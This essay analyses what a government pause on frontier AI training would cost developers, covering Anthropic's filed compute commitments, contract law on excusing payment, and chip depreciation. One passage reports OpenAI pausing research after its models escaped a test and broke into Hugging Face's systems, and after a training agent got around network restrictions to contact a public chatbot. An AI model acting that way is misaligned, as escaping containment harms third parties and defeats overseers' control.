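The 13% loss looks modest only because computing power grows so much by the later years. Customers get no service for the first two years, so a developer would have no sales income to pay for its machines. Gan's version with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of full-time safety research, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but it assumes that safety research is more productive. In either version, machines doing safety research cannot also serve customers and earn the income that keeps a developer solvent.

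## Which payments developers would still owe

How much a developer must earn to survive a pause depends on which payments it would still owe. Outsiders used to have to guess, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies that published little about their contracts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the first detailed account of what a leading developer has promised its suppliers. Anthropic filed it in October, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and amended it in November.

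By November 10, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company must pay $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion, apparently including that $70.7 billion, before the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest from 2031 to 2045.

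### Why Anthropic does not owe the whole sum now

Anthropic's $900.9 billion in payments would fall due over many years, not on the first day of a pause. Less than 8% of the total falls due in the first year, and about half falls due after 2030. Later payments also take less money to cover today, because money set aside for them earns interest in the meantime. If Anthropic paid the last $449 billion in equal yearly amounts from 2031 to 2045, about $210 billion invested at 7% at the end of 2026 would cover it.

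Suppliers usually have to deliver before they can collect, and many have not delivered yet. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports that an estimated $451.2 billion of the total is rent on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started by September 30. (The sum is close to the $451.6 billion due before 2031 only by coincidence.)

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things. When the first filing appeared, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $417 billion of contracts to an estimate for later chip capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. AIStockWire's tracker shows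 $671.5 billion. It leaves out data center leases because a tenant often resells leased space as cloud computing, so adding both could count the same money twice.

The first-year bill is small compared with later ones. If $70.7 billion falls due by September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, the payments in between average about $117 billion a year. Much more would therefore fall due during a one-year pause in 2029 than during one now, which supports the argument for pausing early. Anthropic was counting on growth to pay these bills, telling investors in the filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

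### From the easiest exits to the hardest

Anthropic's commitments differ more in how it can leave them than in what they buy. The table starts with the easiest to escape.

| Commitment | Amount ($ billion) | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Computing from SpaceXAI, through 2029 | up to 120.5 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Deals with termination rights or unmet conditions | 213.8 | Anthropic or the supplier ends the deal, or a condition fails |
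| Extra capacity on Google's TPU chips, 2028–2031 | 125–150 (estimate) | Payment depends on delivery, price and deployment |
| Leases that had not started by September 30 | 451.2 (estimate) | Some allow termination or depend on conditions; others bind for many years |
| Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 276.2 | Only the supplier's serious breach, or Microsoft's failure to deliver |

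The rows add up to about $1.2 trillion, more than Anthropic's own total, because they overlap. Some leases that have not started also depend on unmet conditions. The first filing left the TPU estimate out of its table of commitments.

The SpaceXAI contracts show that a binding debt can be much smaller than the headline figure. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described the original agreement, at $1.25 billion a month for three years. Either party could end it on 90 days' notice, which would cost about $3.75 billion. The companies have since expanded the arrangement. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) reports that payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither side can cancel the two current agreements during their initial periods,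 which end in January and March 2027.

If a government ordered a pause after both periods had ended, Anthropic could give notice and pay for about three more months, a total of $9.3 billion. If the order came now, Anthropic could leave one agreement in early April and the other by the end of May, according to the dates in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). It would owe less than $19 billion in the meantime.

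Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. About half of that, $5.0 billion, went on short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, according to the filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The supplier was probably SpaceX. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX about the same sum that quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers.

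Anthropic uses those machines for more than training. Techopedia quotes Anthropic's Brown announcing that the company would run Claude for customers on Colossus, the Memphis computing cluster covered by the SpaceX deal. A developer that canceled such a contract would have to serve those customers on other machines, but a research pause would free some up.

Suppose a developer pays $4 billion a year for machines under a contract it cannot cancel, and uses half of them for training and half for serving customers. It pays another $2 billion a year for machines under a contract it can cancel, and these also serve customers. When a research pause idles the training machines, the developer uses them to serve customers instead and cancels the second contract. Its annual bill falls from $6 billion to $4 billion, with no change in service.

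That works only if the models run well on different kinds of chips. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This makes it better placed than most developers to do this, but it might still struggle to get the canceled capacity back after the pause, because another customer could have taken it.

### Promises that depend on someone else

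Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion by November 2. According to the filing, $213.8 billion of that was subject to "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". Many of these conditions concern the supplier. For example, the cloud company Nscale must make its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another cloud company, ends if Lambda does not secure a lease for its site.

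A pause could therefore end some contracts without a court ruling. If lenders lost confidence and a supplier could not finance its data center, Anthropic would not have to pay for it. But if the supplier found the money and met the other terms, Anthropic would have to accept the capacity whether or not it could still train models.

These exits would help Anthropic little in the first year of a pause. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027. The exits would help much more in a pause that lasted until 2029.

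Leases tend to bind developers for longer than cloud contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one of Anthropic's leases is a 20-year agreement with the data center company TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, and TeraWulf is due to hand over the site in late 2027 and early 2028. A one-year pause starting now would end before most of that rent began. A pause of several years would leave Anthropic paying for a site it leased when it expected to keep training larger models.

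However, a lease on a building doesn't always commit the tenant to buy chips for it. Anthropic says that at its own dedicated sites, it secures the data center early and waits to order accelerators until its needs "are more certain". Accelerators made up $6 billion of the hypothetical data center's $10 billion price, so a developer that had committed only to the building when a pause began could avoid most of the cost.

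Anthropic can also postpone some chip rent that it cannot escape. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of IOU, in place of quarterly rent on chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during the agreement's "Breach Period", and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. A $1 billion rent bill paid this way would grow to about $1.19 billion in two years at the lower rate and $1.29 billion at the higher one. Deferring rent would help Anthropic through a short pause but leave it with more debt.

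### The $276.2 billion minimum

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the hardest to leave. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Spread evenly over each contract's term, these minimums come to about $34 billion a year. They apply "regardless of actual usage", so Anthropic cannot reduce them by leaving machines idle.

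Anthropic can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. A government order to stop training would not put any supplier in breach.

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The effect of a pause depends on when that payment is due. Amazon's $110 billion minimum averages $11 billion a year over ten years. If spending were measured every year and Anthropic used only $5 billion of Amazon's computing during a one-year pause, it would owe another $6 billion at once. If spending were measured only at the end of the contract, Anthropic could make up the shortfall by spending about $11.7 billion in each of the other nine years. That would make a short pause much easier to survive, but Anthropic would still have to spend the full $110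 billion.

### What OpenAI has signed and what it only plans

OpenAI has made no comparable public filing, so its position is harder to judge. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, including the maximum value of deals that let OpenAI buy "up to" a set amount. About $300 billion is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Public documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel the contracts that make up $688 billion of the total. It can cancel part of the remaining $42.4 billion, which is with CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras.

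OpenAI's spending plans are a separate matter. In February 2026, it told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. A July presentation put spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July figure is 43% higher, though this may be partly because it includes more kinds of spending.

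Both figures are forecasts, which do not oblige OpenAI to pay anyone. If a pause led it to return from the July plan to the February one, it would avoid up to $256 billion of spending without necessarily breaking any contract. Some of its $730.4 billion of contracts may run past 2030, and the $856 billion plan may include costs that none of them covers, so subtracting one total from the other would not reliably show how much spending is uncommitted.

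Reported commitments may overstate what developers must pay, as Anthropic's case suggests. Zinner's newsletter had cited a report that Anthropic would spend $200 billion with Google Cloud over five years. The first filing gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over more than seven years, which Anthropic raised to $121.3 billion a week later. Zinner warns that the reported and filed figures may not cover the same agreements. But a similar gap between OpenAI's reported and required payments would greatly change the cost of a pause, since OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts on AIStockWire's tracker.

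### How a ban on training would affect a contract

A developer cannot cancel a "non-cancelable" contract just because its plans have changed. A new law can still excuse the developer from paying, depending on what the law forbids and on the contract's terms.

A court would start with what each side promised. In a take-or-pay contract, the supplier promises to provide computing capacity and the developer promises to pay for it. A research pause would not make it illegal to do either. Amazon could still run its data centers, and Anthropic could still pay it. A construction halt is different because it could forbid a supplier to build what it had promised. The supplier might then have a legal excuse for not delivering, and the developer would normally not have to pay for capacity that never arrived.

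The court would then look for a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when something beyond its control, such as a flood, a war or a government order, prevents it from performing. Such clauses often do not excuse a party from paying. Microsoft's standard customer agreement, for example, covers government action but exempts the customer's payments from the clause. A developer spending $44.9 billion could negotiate different terms, so the standard agreement shows only where the negotiations might have started.

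New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the operators of a roller-skating rink could not get the liability insurance their lease required. The state's highest court refused to excuse them because the lease's force majeure clause did not mention that kind of problem. A clause that lists "government orders" would help a developer more than one that lists only natural disasters and war, but the developer would still have to show that the order prevented it from paying.

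A change-in-law clause determines who bears the cost if a new law prevents performance or makes it more burdensome. It might let the parties adjust the price, postpone their duties or end the contract. Such clauses are common in long-term energy and construction contracts, and a closely related type of clause has released a buyer from a take-or-pay commitment.

In *International Minerals & Chemical v. Llano* (1985), a potash producer in New Mexico had agreed to pay for a minimum amount of natural gas. It then changed its process because of new state limits on air pollution, and the new process needed less gas. A federal appeals court excused it from the minimum under a clause that adjusted the amount if events beyond the buyer's control kept it from taking the gas. A similar clause could excuse a developer if a pause order prevented it from using its machines.

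It is unclear whether Anthropic's largest contracts would excuse it from paying during a pause. The company published 33 exhibits with its first filing, including a partly redacted chip lease, but no cloud service contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Zinner notes that the minimums with Google and Amazon are subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions". Those exceptions could determine who pays tens of billions of dollars during a pause.

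Equipment leases can be stricter than cloud contracts. Many contain a "hell or high water" clause, which requires the business leasing the equipment to keep paying whatever happens to the equipment or the business. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most US states have adopted, applies a similar rule to finance leases, where the owner mainly provides the money and someone else supplies the equipment. Once a business accepts equipment under such a lease, it generally has to pay even if it has a dispute with the supplier.

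### When the contract is silent

If the contract doesn't settle who bears the risk, the developer can turn to general contract law. American courts may excuse a party under the doctrine of impracticability if an unexpected event makes its promise extremely difficult or illegal to perform. A government order can count as such an event. But the developer has promised to pay money, and courts rarely excuse payment because a company has lost income.

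*Northern Indiana Public Service v. Carbon County Coal* (1986) shows how strict this rule can be. An electric utility had agreed to buy coal for 20 years at prices that later looked far too high. State regulators then stopped it from passing the extra cost on to its customers. The utility argued that this order excused it from the contract, but a federal appeals court upheld damages of $181 million because the order had made the coal unprofitable without preventing the utility from buying or burning it. Suppliers would make the same argument against a developer that could still use its machines, but only at a loss.

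Frustration of purpose is a better argument for a developer. It applies when both sides can still perform, but an event has destroyed the main reason for the contract. In the classic English case, *Krell v Henry* (1903), a man rented rooms to watch King Edward VII's coronation procession. The king fell ill and the procession did not take place, so the court released the man from paying the rest of the rent.

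Another case from the same year is closer to a training ban. In *Herne Bay Steam Boat v Hutton*, a man had hired a boat to take passengers to see the king review the navy and to cruise around the fleet. The review was cancelled, but the fleet was still there. The court held that he had to pay because the boat could still serve one of its purposes. Computing capacity similarly has two purposes, training models and running them for customers.

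Suppliers could cite developers' own announcements to support this argument. Anthropic agreed to buy Amazon's capacity "to train and run" its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Google Cloud (2025) said Anthropic chose TPUs partly because of its experience in training and serving models on them. Anthropic (2026) said a further order of TPU capacity would help it "serve extraordinary demand from customers worldwide".

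A developer could answer that it bought far more capacity than its customers need. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing, according to Zinner, and Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. Training and research probably used much of the rest. But a court could decide that machines with a lawful use still have value to the developer, even if most of them would earn little.

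California's Supreme Court took that view in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944). A car dealer had leased a site for five years, mainly to sell new cars, and the government restricted their sale a few months later, after the US entered the Second World War. The landlords offered to lower the rent and let him use the site for other business, but he left. The court held that he still owed rent because he could have sold some new cars or used the site in other ways, and because the risk of wartime restrictions had been foreseeable when he signed.

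Developers would also have a weaker case if a pause was foreseeable when they signed, which is a particular problem for their newest contracts. AIStockWire traced $245 billion of commitments that Anthropic signed or amended after June 2026, as calls for a pause were growing. Anthropic has also told investors that its models may "imminently" speed up AI progress enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy. It would have trouble persuading a judge that it had never considered the possibility of government limits.

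The customer won in at least one wartime case. In *20th Century Lites v. Goodman* (1944), a California business had rented neon signs before the government banned lighting them at night. A lower court released the business from further payments because the ban had taken away almost everything it was paying for. A developer could make a similar argument about a cluster it had rented only for training and could not practically use for anything else.

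### The length and scope of the order

A pause of known length would be less likely to release a developer from its contracts than an indefinite one. In *National Carriers v Panalpina* (1981), a tenant with a ten-year lease lost the use of a warehouse for about 20 months because the city closed the only road to it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the tenant still had to pay, since it could use the warehouse again before the lease ended. A one-year research pause would take up an even smaller part of Amazon's ten-year contract.

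The House of Lords had decided differently in *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick, Kerr* (1918). The government had stopped work on a reservoir during the First World War, and nobody knew when it could resume. The judges held that the contract had ended because building the reservoir after such a long interruption would amount to a different job. An AI pause that might last for decades, as in MIRI's proposed treaty, would resemble the reservoir case more than the warehouse case.

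American and English law also offer different relief. An American court can suspend a duty during a temporary obstacle and revive it afterwards. In English law, frustration ends the whole contract, so judges have reason to be cautious about applying it. In 2021, the High Court rejected cinema operators' argument that COVID-19 closures had temporarily suspended their rent. A developer with an English contract might therefore have to choose between paying through a two-year pause and arguing that the contract had ended permanently.

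A broader order could leave a developer owing less. If the government banned serving models as well as training them, the machines would lose both of their main purposes, and the developer would have a much stronger argument that its contracts had been frustrated. Suppliers could still argue that the developer should use the capacity for other work or rent it to someone else, if the contract allowed that. But a ban on serving would weaken the suppliers' best argument when the developer lost its income.

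A partial ban might excuse part of a developer's payments. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), an Illinois bankruptcy court considered a restaurant that the state's COVID-19 order had limited to takeout and delivery. Its lease's force majeure clause covered government orders, and the restaurant estimated that it could not use 75% of its space. The court held that the restaurant still owed at least 25% of the rent. If a cloud contract had a similar clause, a developer that lost the use of half its machines could argue for paying half the fee.

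Developers would also have to be careful about which machines they left idle. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a company needed licenses for five fishing boats and received only three. It assigned them to other boats and refused to pay for one it had hired, saying it could not legally use that boat. The judges made the company pay because it had chosen which boats to license. A developer that moved all its customers from Amazon's machines to Google's could face the same objection if it then told Amazon that the pause had left it with nothing to run.

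### Refusing to pay

A developer with no legal excuse could still stop paying and negotiate. Under an ordinary contract, the supplier could claim its lost profit, minus whatever it earned or could reasonably have earned by renting the machines to someone else. For the idle half of the hypothetical data center, that deduction would reduce the claim from $1.2 billion to $0.7 billion. A take-or-pay contract can give the supplier a stronger claim, and it may be able to demand the full minimum payment, because American courts have often treated that payment as one of two ways for the buyer to keep its promise.

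Even so, suppliers often settle for less. American gas pipelines built up huge take-or-pay debts in the 1980s, when demand and prices fell, and gas producers settled many of their claims for a fraction of the contracts' face value. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have another reason to compromise with Anthropic, because they own shares in it and could lose more from its bankruptcy than from a few years of lower fees. The three companies would have less reason to accept a discount early in a pause, because Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

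Lawmakers could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the pause order which payments developers would still owe. They could suspend minimum payments for capacity that a developer could no longer use, or extend each contract by the length of the pause. Either measure would protect developers by moving the loss to their suppliers, who might then seek compensation from the government.

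## What idle computing equipment would lose in value

The loss on idle accelerators depends on what they could have earned and how fast they become outdated, regardless of who bears it. Investors were already arguing about how long an AI chip stays valuable, because its assumed lifespan affects the reported profits of most large technology companies. That lifespan would matter even more in a pause, since the chips would keep aging while earning nothing.

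### Book value, economic life and resale value

Accounting depreciation spreads the price of a machine over the years its owner expects to use it. A company that pays $50,000 for an accelerator and expects to use it for six years usually records a cost of $8,333 a year. These yearly costs involve no further payment, because the company paid for the accelerator at the start. The accelerator's book value is the part of its price that the company has not yet recorded as a cost.

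A chip's economic life lasts as long as the chip earns more than it costs to run. It can end before the chip's accounting life does, if customers switch to better chips, or continue for years afterwards.

Resale value is what a buyer would pay for a chip today. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) warns that few used AI chips change hands and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the loan agreements of three neoclouds, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, do not let them sell their accelerator servers in the ordinary course of business. The best evidence of what old chips are worth is therefore the hourly rent they earn.

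A pause could leave equipment's book value far above its resale value. Under US rules, a company lowers the book value to the market price only if the total cash it expects the equipment to bring in is less than the book value. Suppose a company's accelerators have a book value of $4 billion but would sell for $2.5 billion. If the company expects them to earn $4.5 billion after the pause, it reports no loss. If it expects $3.5 billion, it reports a loss of $1.5 billion. That loss would be an estimate of income the company no longer expects, so adding it to the lost income would count the same loss twice.

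### Michael Burry's case for shorter lives

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, argues that technology companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it could hide $176 billion of depreciation between 2026 and 2028 (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

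Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and each does more work than the last. Burry argues that this shortens the economic life of older chips, which skeptics often put at about three years. The companies depreciate their equipment over longer periods. Alphabet and CoreWeave use six years for servers, Meta uses five and a half, and Amazon uses five for some of its machines. *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026) notes that the hyperscalers have been lengthening these periods since 2020, and that only Amazon has shortened any. Alphabet raised its 2023 earnings forecast by $3 billion after it added a year or two to the expected life of its equipment.

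The companies reply that old chips still work and still have users. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Nvidia's finance chief said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve".

The hardware seems to last. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. Neither company did so because the chips had stopped working. One US research cluster had to replace only six of its 1,056 accelerators, over about two and a half years for the older chips and five months for the newer ones.

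"Just because something is used does not mean it is profitable," Burry wrote, comparing old chips to the old planes that airlines keep for the Thanksgiving rush. In October he likened the arguments for long chip lives to those of investors in the 1960s computer boom, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Инвестор, предсказавший кризис 2008 года, сравнил ажиотаж вокруг Nvidia с «компьютерным пузырём»*. In that boom, leasing companies bought IBM mainframes and spread the cost over many years. Several took heavy losses after IBM brought out better machines in 1970.

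### What old chips earned in 2026

Rents fell quickly when the chips were new. By Zeoli's figures, an hour on Nvidia's H100 cost more than $8 in the summer of 2023, and by October 2025 a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour. One-year contracts then rose to $2.35 in March 2026, and on September 7 the H100 was at $3.28 on the data company Ornn's rental index, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

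Indexes of these prices often disagree. In mid-October, one index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rents below come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), except the A100's, which comes from Zeoli. The last column comes from Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*.

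| Nvidia chip | Year announced | Rent per hour, late 2026 | Hourly price of a five-year contract, as a share of a one-month contract's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | $1.02–1.58 | 80% |
| H100 | 2022 | $2.95 | 60% |
| H200 | 2023 | $6.88 | 44% |
| B200 | 2024 | $9.52 | 54% |
| B300 | 2025 | $10.85 | 54% |

The contract prices are analysts' estimates, not offers that a customer could accept. By these estimates, rents for the newest chips would fall steeply, while rents for the A100, which have already dropped, would fall more slowly. An hour on a B200 in the fourth or fifth year would cost about 31% of what it costs now.

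The evidence therefore partly supports both sides. A six-year-old A100 still rents for about three times what it costs to run, so its economic life is longer than three years. But it lost most of its value early, which equal yearly depreciation charges do not reflect. Even *Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026), which the venture capital firm a16z published to show that old chips are not obsolete, found that A100 and H100 rents had spent more time below the line for six-year straight-line depreciation than above it.

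These rents are also a poor guide to what rents would be during a pause, because a shortage of new chips has kept them high. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head at the time, joked that once the next generation shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away", meaning the H100 and its relatives. That has not happened, because customers could not buy as many of the newer chips as they wanted. Nvidia expects supply to stay tight until at least early 2028, but a research pause would free many machines at once and could end the shortage sooner.

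### What an idle cluster costs

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would cost $5 billion at $50,000 per accelerator, including its share of servers, networking and storage. Zeoli uses $40,000 for an H100 bought in 2023, and newer chips cost more, so $50,000 is a reasonable round figure. If the cluster's cost is written off evenly over six years, it loses about $69 million in value a month. Over three years, it loses about $139 million a month.

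If the owner borrowed $4 billion of the price at 7%, interest adds about $23 million a month at first. Turning the machines off saves $10 million a month in electricity, assuming each machine normally works 500 hours a month, or a little over two-thirds of the time, and uses 20 cents of power an hour, four times Zeoli's figure for the smaller A100. Depreciation plus interest, minus the electricity saved, comes to $82 million a month on the six-year schedule and $152 million on the three-year one.

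Those totals show roughly what the owner has to earn back each month. The cost of leaving the cluster idle is instead how much worse off the owner is in a month when the machines don't run than in a month when they do. This comparison assumes the machines would have earned $4 an hour. That is far below the B200's rental price in November, but long contracts are cheaper by the hour and the shortage had raised November's prices. The table leaves out building rent and wages because they would be the same in both months.

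| Millions of dollars a month | Running | Idle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent received | 200 | 0 | −200 |
| Electricity | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Interest | −23 | −23 | 0 |
| Depreciation over six years | −69 | −69 | 0 |
| Profit or loss | 98 | −92 | −190 |

An idle month costs $190 million, which is the lost rent minus the electricity saved. This figure excludes interest and depreciation because they are the same whether or not the machines run. Adding them to the lost rent, with depreciation on the three-year schedule, would give $362 million but count much of the loss twice, because the rent was supposed to pay for the machines and the loan.

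Under the three-year schedule, the running month would make a profit of $28 million and the idle month would lose $162 million, so the difference would still be $190 million. Burry and the companies could therefore disagree about the accounts and still agree on what an idle month costs, as long as they expected the same rent.

Over a year, the loss comes to $2.28 billion, almost half of what the cluster cost. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, and that can continue while the cluster sits idle. If chips instead wore out through use, an idle year would add a year to the end of their working life, and the owner could recover much of the loss later.

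Leaving a machine idle loses the most money when the machine is new. Zeoli calculated that an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023 earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, and he expects it to earn about $12,000 a year in years four to six. Leaving it idle in the first year would have cost nearly three times as much as leaving it idle in the sixth. Most of the industry's machines are also fairly new. Zeoli estimates that if the number of installed chips grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are no more than two years old.

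### How much would stand idle

Developers use their machines to serve customers, to carry out the final training runs that produce the models they release, and to do the research that leads up to those runs.

In 2024, OpenAI's computing cost $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion (31% of the total) for serving models to users, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research group. In 2025, Anthropic's computing cost $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion (40%) for serving, by Epoch AI's reading of similar reports. Epoch AI also uses a 40% share for OpenAI after the launch of GPT-5.

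Figures from Anthropic's public filing suggest a smaller share for serving, about 27% in the first half of 2026, though they may exclude the cost of serving free users. Research and training probably take 60% to 75% of a leading developer's computing. These are shares of spending rather than of machines, but they are the best guide available.

How much equipment a pause would idle depends on how lawmakers define it. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most research computing goes into steps before the final training run, such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. An order that banned only large final runs could therefore leave most of a developer's research machines busy, and what the developer learned in the meantime would help it train a better model once the order ended. An order that also covered the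 earlier steps would idle far more equipment.

OpenAI has paused part of its own research twice. The first pause followed an incident in July, when its models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold.

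Much of OpenAI's other work continued. It ran smaller training jobs and evaluations, and it moved safety research to more secure systems before other work. It also added monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing as the monitored activity. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that customers would not be charged for it. Some of the freed capacity therefore went to safety work and smaller experiments. OpenAI did not say how many machines stood idle or whether any served customers instead. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

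The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an AI agent in training got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25 and ended it on October 1. It stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for software developers kept running. OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one, so it lost some completed work as well as time. OpenAI again did not disclose the cost. It expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

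If 60% of the hypothetical cluster did research and all of it stopped for two weeks, the length of OpenAI's first pause, the loss would be about $53 million. OpenAI has many more machines than the hypothetical cluster, but not all of its research stopped. Its pauses were also too short to affect rents, and falling rents could cause much of the loss in a long pause.

### Moving the machines to customers

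Suppose a developer uses 60,000 of the cluster's accelerators for research and training and 40,000 for serving. A strict research pause stops all the research and training. At $4 an hour, the 60,000 accelerators could have earned $114 million a month after electricity, which is roughly what the developer loses if they stand idle.

The developer can reduce the loss by using the idle machines to serve customers or by renting them out. But other developers would do the same, so prices would fall, perhaps also for machines that were already serving customers. The table shows the monthly loss in millions of dollars, using assumed values for the lower prices.

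| Share of research machines moved to serving | Price per hour | Earned by the moved machines | Loss on research machines | Loss on machines already serving | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | 0 | 114 | 0 | 114 |
| Half | $3 | 42 | 72 | 20 | 92 |
| 90% | $3 | 76 | 38 | 20 | 58 |
| 90% | $2 | 49 | 65 | 40 | 105 |

Moving 90% of the machines halves the loss if the price falls only to $3, but saves the developer very little if it falls to $2, mainly because the machines that were already serving also earn less. Part of that loss could come later, since some customers would keep paying the old price until their long contracts expired. Lower prices on those machines are a transfer to customers, so society would lose much less than the last column shows.

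A price of $2 is possible, since H100 rents fell by more than half in their first two years without any pause. How far prices would fall in a pause depends on how much extra capacity the market could absorb. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

If the developers used half of the world's AI computing, and 60% of that went on research and training, a strict pause binding all of them would free 30% of the world's total. The supply available for the work using the other 70% would then rise by about 43%. Their share could be higher now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the rest of the world.

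Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If demand doubled every year and no new machines arrived, customers would take up the extra 43% in about six months. But new machines would arrive, and demand might grow more slowly if models stopped improving.

Not every research machine would be suited to running trained models for users. Developers pay for fast networks that let thousands of accelerators train one model together, but running a trained model usually takes a much smaller group of machines. A customer would pay little extra for a network larger than that.

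### Why owners would keep renting at low prices

Once an owner has bought a machine, renting it out makes sense whenever the rent exceeds the cost of running it. In the example, electricity costs 20 cents an hour, so an owner offered 50 cents is better off accepting than switching the machine off. The purchase price and the interest don't affect the choice, because the owner cannot avoid either.

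The lowest price an owner would accept depends on which costs it can avoid. Zeoli puts the cost of running an A100 at about 40 cents an hour, with 5 cents for power and the rest for data center space. An owner that could give up the space would want at least 40 cents an hour, while one that had to keep paying for it under a long lease would accept anything above 5 cents.

To earn back its purchase price, the hypothetical cluster has to bring in about $2.04 an hour, which covers electricity, interest and six years of depreciation but not rent for the building. If the machines are useful for only three years, it needs $3.44. At prices between 20 cents and $2.04, the owner would keep the machines running but would not recover its money. The machines would then be stranded assets despite being in use, a possibility that Burry says the companies overlook.

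Rents would probably not fall all the way to running cost, because cheap computing attracts new uses. Ornn expects old chips to keep earning money from work that can wait for a slow machine, such as long-running agents, large batches of tests and reinforcement learning. However, a research pause could ban much of the reinforcement learning.

The most that customers would pay to rent accelerators would fall too. Cape Fear Advisors observe that a customer won't pay more for an hour of computing than it would spend to produce that hour itself. A developer with thousands of idle machines can produce an hour for little more than the price of electricity. During a pause, some of the biggest customers for rented accelerators would therefore stop renting, and neoclouds without long contracts would lose them first.

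### How new chips speed up the loss

Suppose a new chip does three times as much work in an hour as an old one and rents for $6 an hour. For work that either can do, nobody would pay more than $2 an hour for the old chip. If the new chip's rent then fell to $3, the old one could rent for at most $1, and its owner would lose half the income from it even though the chip worked as well as before.

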